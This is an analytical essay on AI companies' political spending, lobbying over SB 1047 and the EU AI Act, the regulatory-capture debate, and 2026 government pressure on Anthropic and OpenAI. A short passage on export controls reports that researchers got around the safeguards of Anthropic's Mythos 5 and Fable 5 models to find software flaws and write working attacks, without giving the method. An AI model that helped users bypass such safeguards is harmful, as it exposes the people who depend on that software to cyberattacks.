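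Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including one in California that it announced in 2025 with a promise of about $20 million. White's total excludes these committees because it covers only federal races.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress without clearly gaining a vote for lighter regulation. The race is poor evidence that money decides elections, since Bores lost even though the network supporting him spent more.

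After the primaries, the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The largest AI spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

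Public First's record was also mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who then lost. It also spent $960,000 on a Republican in an Alabama primary who later lost the general election.

These defeats do not show that voters rejected the candidates because of AI money. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost anyway. There is better evidence that AI itself was unpopular, because voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night.

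Win rates can overstate a super PAC's influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI industry's super PAC networks, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Small gifts to candidates who will win anyway still reward legislators' loyalty and make the donor look powerful.

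That appearance of power may affect rules more than the election results do. A legislator who expects $8 million of hostile advertisements might drop the 60-day bill before anyone spends a dollar, so spending records cannot show how common such decisions are. The threat is presumably weaker after November. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

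### The fight over SB 1047

AI companies used several of these channels to influence California's SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut their models down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

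OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Yew and Judge note that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the risk of jail came from a perjury clause about lying to the state about safety.

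Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, then made several of the changes Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Amodei wrote afterwards that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

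Under Carpenter's test, regulatory capture requires that the industry intended and caused a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards its own. The companies' intent is clear, because they published letters asking for the defeat of California's SB 1047. Policy also moved in the direction most of them wanted. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, does not ban unreasonably risky releases or require outside audits.

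Whether the veto of SB 1047 harmed the public is disputed. The legislature had passed the bill by a wide margin, which is some evidence that it served the public interest. But Carpenter's suggestion to infer the public interest from statutes doesn't help here, since the bill never became law. Its opponents also included people outside the large companies, such as Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li's opposition is hard to interpret, though, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

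There is no proof that the companies caused Newsom's veto. His stated reasons would support a broader law, which most of the bill's opponents did not want, and he signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. He may also have acted on his own initiative to protect California's economy. Proving that the companies caused the veto would require evidence that he changed his mind because of what they said or offered.

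The August amendments are a stronger case on this point, since Anthropic asked for particular changes in writing and Wiener made them. Harm to the public is even harder to show, though, because the changes may have helped the bill pass. The fight over SB 1047 is therefore good evidence of influence, but it does not establish capture.

### The drive for preemption

If Congress overrode state AI laws, companies would no longer have to fight bills like SB 1047 one at a time. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules.

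Large technology companies lobbied for the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, as did many state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In the autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

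In 2026 the campaign moved into the elections, with Leading the Future spending against Bores. In August Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Public First, told Gold that six months earlier "nobody" in Congress had considered AI regulation an immediate priority, but that more and more members now thought AI safety was urgent. He predicted major legislation within eight months. Carson has an obvious reason to sound optimistic, but two bipartisan AI safety bills were moving through Congress at the time.

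Companies have a reasonable argument for preemption, since fifty different reporting rules could cost a lot of money without making any model safer. This argument supports replacing state laws with a federal standard, which could be strict, but it does not support the 2025 ban, which included no standard. It is therefore useful to ask what any preemption bill would still require of developers.

The industry's defeat in 2025 also shows the limits of its influence. It had allies in the White House and far more lobbyists than its opponents, but it lost by a nearly unanimous vote. Stigler's theory helps explain this, because the proposed ban on state AI laws threatened well-organised groups, including state governments, as well as the general public. AI companies have so far been more successful at weakening state bills, such as New York's RAISE Act, than at removing states' power to pass them.

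### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

In Europe too, companies have won changes to a law without defeating it. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a figure that 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

Mistral had a well-connected lobbyist in Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had helped to found the company. He had been known as a critic of the technology industry while in office, but he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. The final act instead imposed binding duties, which are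 lighter for open models unless they pose systemic risks. France may have wanted to help Mistral for its own reasons, in the hope of having a national AI champion.

Lobbying continued after the EU's AI Act became law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the main safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

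The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. The standards were indeed late, so the delay might have happened without any letter. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had suggested in early 2024 that some companies could be deliberately slowing down the standards bodies. If that were true, companies would have helped create the reason for the delay. But the possibility came up in only one of the 17 interviews, and testing it would require the standards bodies' internal records.

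## Do safety rules shield large AI companies from competition?

In most of these lobbying campaigns, large companies wanted less regulation. Some critics worry instead that large companies welcome strict safety rules because small competitors cannot afford to follow them. If these critics are right, a testing law meant to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI may protect both companies from competition.

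### The barrier-to-entry argument

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its version of the argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because legal shops had to close. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The advocates make a rule respectable, while the developers make sure it costs their rivals more than it costs them. A developer may sincerely share the advocates' fears and still profit from the rule.

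R Street thinks competition gives AI developers a motive to seek regulatory capture. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. A company that struggles to stay ahead by building better models may turn to the state for help. Large companies also already have lobbyists, unlike competitors that have yet to be founded. This plausibly explains why a developer might seek capture, but R Street does not name an AI safety law that has pushed small developers out of the market.

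In the opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of building a "protective moat" around the company. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, draws a parallel with the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that kept out new airlines. The parallel is weak so far, because the board could keep a newcomer out by refusing it a licence, whereas no American law requires a licence to build or release an AI model.

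Many of the best-known critics have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and its founders help to fund Leading the Future, an election network that wants light regulation. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Yann LeCun warned of regulatory capture in 2023 while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away to compete with OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if rules shielded it from competition, but according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, he warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. He also runs a venture capital firm that backs younger companies, so he has interests on both sides.

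### What compliance costs, and who pays

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for staff, tests and auditors. That is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. The large company could support the law, pay the $5 million and still gain overall if the law removed one serious competitor.

This calculation assumes that the small company has to comply. The main duties of California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold. A $5 million cost would therefore be less than 1 percent of revenue for any company subject to these duties. The company with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing, unless it had trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In that case SB 53 would require it to publish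 some basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, which should cost far less than $5 million.

Few small companies could afford to train such a model. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Even if the full $5 million applied, it would add less than 4 percent to that bill. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. The use of AI policy by companies to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. Another expert doubted that developers were seeking barriers to entry, on the grounds that they did not yet have successful businesses, though they now do.

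The argument is stronger in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. On the same assumptions, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which a start-up with $20 million in revenue and some investors could afford. The European code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks. This may help explain why Mistral, which is much smaller than its American rivals, lobbied so hard for an exemption.

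### When size thresholds fail

A threshold protects small companies from the direct costs of a rule, but they may still lose customers. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google's and Facebook's, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of this effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer that has passed a government test over one too small to need it.

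Safety rules can also hurt start-ups indirectly by discouraging the release of open models. If a developer could be liable for what strangers do with its model, it might stop publishing the weights, and start-ups that build on them would suffer even though the law never applied to them. Critics of SB 1047 often raised this objection.

Delay can also hurt a small company more than a large one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed mandatory outside testing for every model above a computing threshold, and government power to block the release of any such model with unacceptable risks. A start-up with enough money for a year would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait for a test. Google could wait far more easily. A revenue exemption or a strict deadline for the testers would reduce this problem.

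In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball also warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because computing gets cheaper. A revenue threshold largely avoids this problem, and SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. But a company with $50 million in revenue is exempt from SB 53's main duties however dangerous its model is, so exempting small competitors leaves the public less protected from their models.

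Legislatures may also lower a threshold later or add more expensive duties. R Street expects large companies to use their technical knowledge to influence how laws define the developers they cover. But in California and New York, most changes so far have weakened the bills for large developers rather than made them stricter for small ones.

A threshold does not help a company that cannot see the rules. The largest developers read the August framework in draft, but the public has never seen it. This could give those developers an advantage even if complying with the framework cost nothing, because a newcomer cannot plan for a test it knows nothing about or judge whether its next model will need one. This is the clearest way a current American arrangement favours incumbents, and the government could remove much of the advantage by publishing the framework's unclassified terms.

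### Ball's objection to a central regulator

Ball's main objection to a central AI regulator is that anyone who wanted to slow AI down or make it less useful would need to persuade only one agency with broad power over frontier models. This objection applies whether or not AI companies want such a regulator. The professions whose incomes AI threatens could all lobby the agency for protection. They might seek rules like the one in a Nevada bill Ball cites, which would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Such a rule could harm patients and clients while doing nothing to prevent a cyberattack. It would also hurt large AI companies, whereas R Street worries that regulation would benefit them.

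Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that is meant to be technical. Ball also objects that government normally has a monopoly on regulation, which leaves no alternative if its regulator performs badly. Ball would prefer several private bodies to compete under government supervision. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls, has lacked funds and worked with outdated computers despite support from both parties, and Ball fears that Congress would neglect an AI regulator in the same way.

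The chokepoint argument is strong against an agency with a vague mandate over everything AI does, but weaker against one with a narrow mandate. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block models to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A doctors' association would struggle to fit its complaint under any of these. Congress could widen the mandate later, but the association would then have to win a vote in the legislature, where Ball wants such disputes to take place.

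Special interests can influence legislatures too. The truck weight limits that Stigler studied, which seem to have protected the railways, were state laws.

### How to read a company's call for regulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, and IBM also opposed a new agency, so the industry had no common position. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

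Opposition to SB 1047 from large developers is evidence against the idea that they welcome any strict rule. It is weaker evidence on whether they would like a rule that burdens small rivals. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a company seeking protection from smaller competitors would have had little reason to support it.

A company that calls for regulation may be sincerely worried, want an advantage over its rivals, or want to look responsible. These motives can mix, but we would expect different behaviour from each.

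| | Sincere concern | Bid for advantage | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it supports | Rules that bind the company itself, even at some cost | Rules that cost its rivals more | Broad principles, with opposition to specific bills |
| Action before a law requires it | Costly steps | Steps that do not weaken its position | Cheap, visible steps |
| Private lobbying | Matches its public position | Seeks details that hurt rivals | Much less supportive than its public position |
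| Timing | Follows evidence of danger | Follows the company's lead in the market | Follows scandals and elections |

The reputation explanation fits much of the industry's earlier conduct. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The explanation also fits OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2024, when the company endorsed the idea of a licensing agency before anyone had drafted legislation for it, then fought an actual bill. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because the federal government should make such rules. If that was the real reason, we should expect it to support an equally strict federal bill.

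Anthropic's record is less clear. Amodei says the company supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois law. SB 53 exempts start-ups from its main duties, so it would be a poor way to suppress competition from them. A post written from inside Anthropic, preserved in The Code/X Archive, likewise describes the company as trying to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give small ones an advantage.

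But a rule can also give a large company an edge over other large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big firms may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before California's SB 53 required one, so the law probably cost it less than it cost rivals with weaker practices. As with drug approval, though, such an advantage alone does not show capture.

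The timing of Anthropic's demands is also mixed evidence. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests, including third-party tests, before release. OpenAI led the market at the time, so Anthropic had no lead to protect, which counts against the moat explanation. But Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 in 2024, backed transparency laws in 2025, and asked for mandatory testing again in June 2026. By September Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). So after 2024 its demands became stricter as its position improved. Evidence of danger was growing over the same period, and Amodei attributes the change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, so timing alone doesn't show whether the danger or the company's market position mattered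 more.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of frontier AI. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season stunt.

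Under Sacks's test, a company that slowed down alone and lost customers would give strong evidence that it was sincere, because the other two motives rarely justify such a sacrifice. Refusing to slow down is only weak evidence that a company is seeking regulatory capture, because the company might be cynical or might sincerely believe that someone less careful would take its place at the front.

The companies made some promises without waiting for a law. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and continuing access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). This access reduces secrecy and takes staff time, but it burdens a company much less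 than a slowdown would. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic continued to prepare for its own share sale. Waiting could be expensive for OpenAI, though a company may have several reasons to postpone a share sale.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on how it worked. If a speed limit applied only to the most capable models, companies behind the frontier could keep improving and catch up, so a leader trying to block competition would have little reason to request one. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the current leaders would keep their places for longer. Amodei's November essay proposes a slower pace at the frontier and speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*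 (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

An agreement between companies could harm competition more directly. Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that developers can coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had already coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

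Ball notes that developers risk antitrust trouble even when they share safety research, so the case for some kind of exemption is reasonable. But an exemption that lets companies exchange test results is much narrower than one that lets them agree on how fast to improve a product. The broader exemption could let companies cut their spending and keep prices high while describing both as safety measures. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin work on safety, which suggests that companies can do a good deal without one.

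### Who gains from the accusation

An accusation of regulatory capture can serve private interests, just as a call for regulation can. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, and list statements by Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun and Delangue among their examples. A company that wants no rules has a reason to say that every rule helps its larger rivals, because defending start-ups is more popular than defending its own freedom from inspection.

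One way to test critics who say safety rules shield large AI companies from competition is to ask whether they would accept a rule that exempted small companies. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 even though the bill exempted small companies, but it argued that the bill would indirectly harm open models.

Ball observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry, but offers no count of lobbying campaigns to support this. The paper adds that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage, and cites Lina Khan's account of how Amazon grew by working around antitrust law. Past restraint is also a limited guide to frontier AI, where companies have far more money at stake and face unusually serious demands for regulation. Still, Ball's observation is some reason to demand specific evidence before treating a company's support for a safety rule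 as an attempt to shut out rivals. The most useful evidence would be a company lobbying to remove an exemption for small developers, or to add a requirement that only its rivals would find expensive.

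## How can governments put political pressure on AI companies?

Government officials can use political leverage to push an AI developer to do something that no law requires, by threatening something the company values, such as its contracts, foreign customers or reputation. In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on frontier developers at least three times, once to remove restrictions on a model and twice to add them.

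Suppose an official asks a company to delay a release, which would cost it $200 million, and hints that refusing could cost it $5 billion of business. If the company sees a 10 percent chance that the official will follow through, refusing has an expected cost of $500 million. Complying makes financial sense at any probability above 4 percent. The threat can work even if the official's legal case is weak, because customers may leave long before a court rules. If the company complies, the official doesn't have to issue an order, so there may be nothing for a judge to review.

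A company will resist a government's threat if it expects a court to step in quickly, if it thinks the government needs its product too much to carry out the threat, or if it cares more about what it would have to give up by complying than about the money it would lose by refusing.

### The case for informal threats

Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends this kind of pressure in industries that are changing quickly. Wu uses "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which an agency tells companies how to behave and hints at what may follow if they don't. Without threats, Wu argues, an agency facing a new technology must either write a binding rule while it still knows little, and perhaps be stuck with a bad rule for years, or do nothing while the industry takes shape. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

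One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to let people use the applications of their choice. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to settle. Jerry Brito's *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) draws the opposite lesson from this case. Madison River never conceded that the commission had authority over the matter, and courts later found repeatedly that it had no power to impose such rules.

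Brito also rejects Wu's choice between a premature rule and doing nothing. An agency can investigate first, and American law lets it make rules quickly in an emergency. Brito also asks how an agency that doesn't know the facts can know that it should intervene. That question has less force for frontier AI than for internet calls, because an attack on a hospital's computers may do irreversible harm while officials are still gathering facts. The point about emergency rules is stronger, because an agency can use them to act fast without acting informally.

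The US Constitution limits government threats meant to silence someone. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group freely, but they may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress its speech, even through other companies. Some of the insurance was illegal, but the justices held that this did not excuse the alleged threat.

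*Vullo* protects speech, so it offers little help to a company that wants to release a product. A developer that delays a model under threat from an official would probably have to rely on other laws. It would have a much better case under *Vullo* if the official made the threat to stop its chief executive from criticising the government. A dispute can involve both products and speech, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic did.

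### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for AI's effect on surveillance.

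The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other as assessments of risk, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential, but both make sense as ways to pressure the company into accepting the terms.

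Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

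The Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. If money had been its only concern, Anthropic should probably have given way. But it told the court that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected to win in court, or to gain customers and staff who admired the refusal.

The government's written reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a real operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach or alter a model after delivering it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. In the memo, Michael also complained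 of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lawfare counted only one publicly reported use of either law before this.

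| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as needed |
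| Actions under review | The section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Finding on free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with how the California court read section 3252, the narrower law. That section is about enemies, and a supplier that openly states its terms and offers to help find a replacement is hard to describe as one. The 2018 law is broader, and the majority held that it covers a supplier with "noble intentions". The majority reasoned that Anthropic may be unable to alter a delivered model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains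 a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deliberate deception, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage", and that a restriction written into a contract deceives nobody. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling gives the Pentagon leverage over all its AI suppliers.

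The courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had set out to make a public example of the company for criticising them. The restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press. In his announcement, he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

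Lin's finding is most convincing for the wider measures. A disagreement over military contracts does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy it. The evidence is more mixed for the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems. The refused term could explain that by itself, although Michael's memo also listed the company's public statements among the reasons. No one disputes that Hegseth threatened Anthropic and then carried out the threat. The claim that officials did so to punish criticism is an inference about motive, and judges who examined much of the same evidence disagreed about it.

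The latest ruling, from September, leaves the designation under the 2018 law in place. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling.

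### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June the government was worried that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when another American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method apparently let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* identifies the company as Amazon. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and develops rival models, so we can't infer its motive from its interests.

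On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Export controls were an odd tool for this problem. An American criminal can use a method of getting around safeguards just as well as a foreign one can, but the letter did not cover Americans. The shutdown stopped American misuse only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

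The legal basis was also doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the hacking abilities gave some factual support to the concern about military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person.

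Another difficulty is that the models never left Anthropic's servers, and customers abroad received answers without seeing the weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that a foreign company could copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. It finds this reply weak because the department does not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

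Anthropic complied but objected that the government's response was overblown and had no technical basis, according to Hadas Gold. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models later returned to wide release.

The second letter, which eased the ban, contains the best evidence of leverage in this episode. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on standards for the two models and on their release. No statute required that commitment. But Lutnick also wrote that the department had assessed the risks and found the safeguards appropriate, so it may have lifted the restrictions for that reason alone. The letter gives no details of the commitment and does not show whether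 Anthropic offered it freely. The company might have, since it was already asking for more government oversight.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, a developer announced that it had shown its models' abilities to the government and would begin with a "small group of trusted partners". Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but it was evidently OpenAI. The government later withheld emails about approved partners from Protect Democracy, and the earliest of these is dated the day before the announcement.

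The announcement cited no law that required the limit. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" while the company and the administration worked out how to apply the June executive order on cybersecurity. This suggests that officials were worried about hacking, as they had been with Fable. OpenAI objected that the approach was unsustainable, Gold reports, but a wide release followed negotiations. Sam Altman then described the talks as "a very productive process".

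The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI agreed to a limited release because it had just watched Anthropic lose two models, and Axios concluded that companies now "need to keep the government happy". But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. It could also have agreed for safety reasons, since a limited release gives defenders the model before attackers get it, or because a dispute would have delayed the release by more than a few weeks. Altman's later praise is weak evidence either way, because a company that expects to negotiate again has good reason to be polite.

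After the release, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. That may be legally correct, but it leaves nobody accountable. OpenAI would have had no official decision to appeal if the partners-only period had lasted six months, and officials could have said the company had made the choice if the model had caused a disaster after its release.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

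An investigation can put pressure on a company before anyone finds that it has broken the law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC had been investigating possible violations of that law since the summer, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

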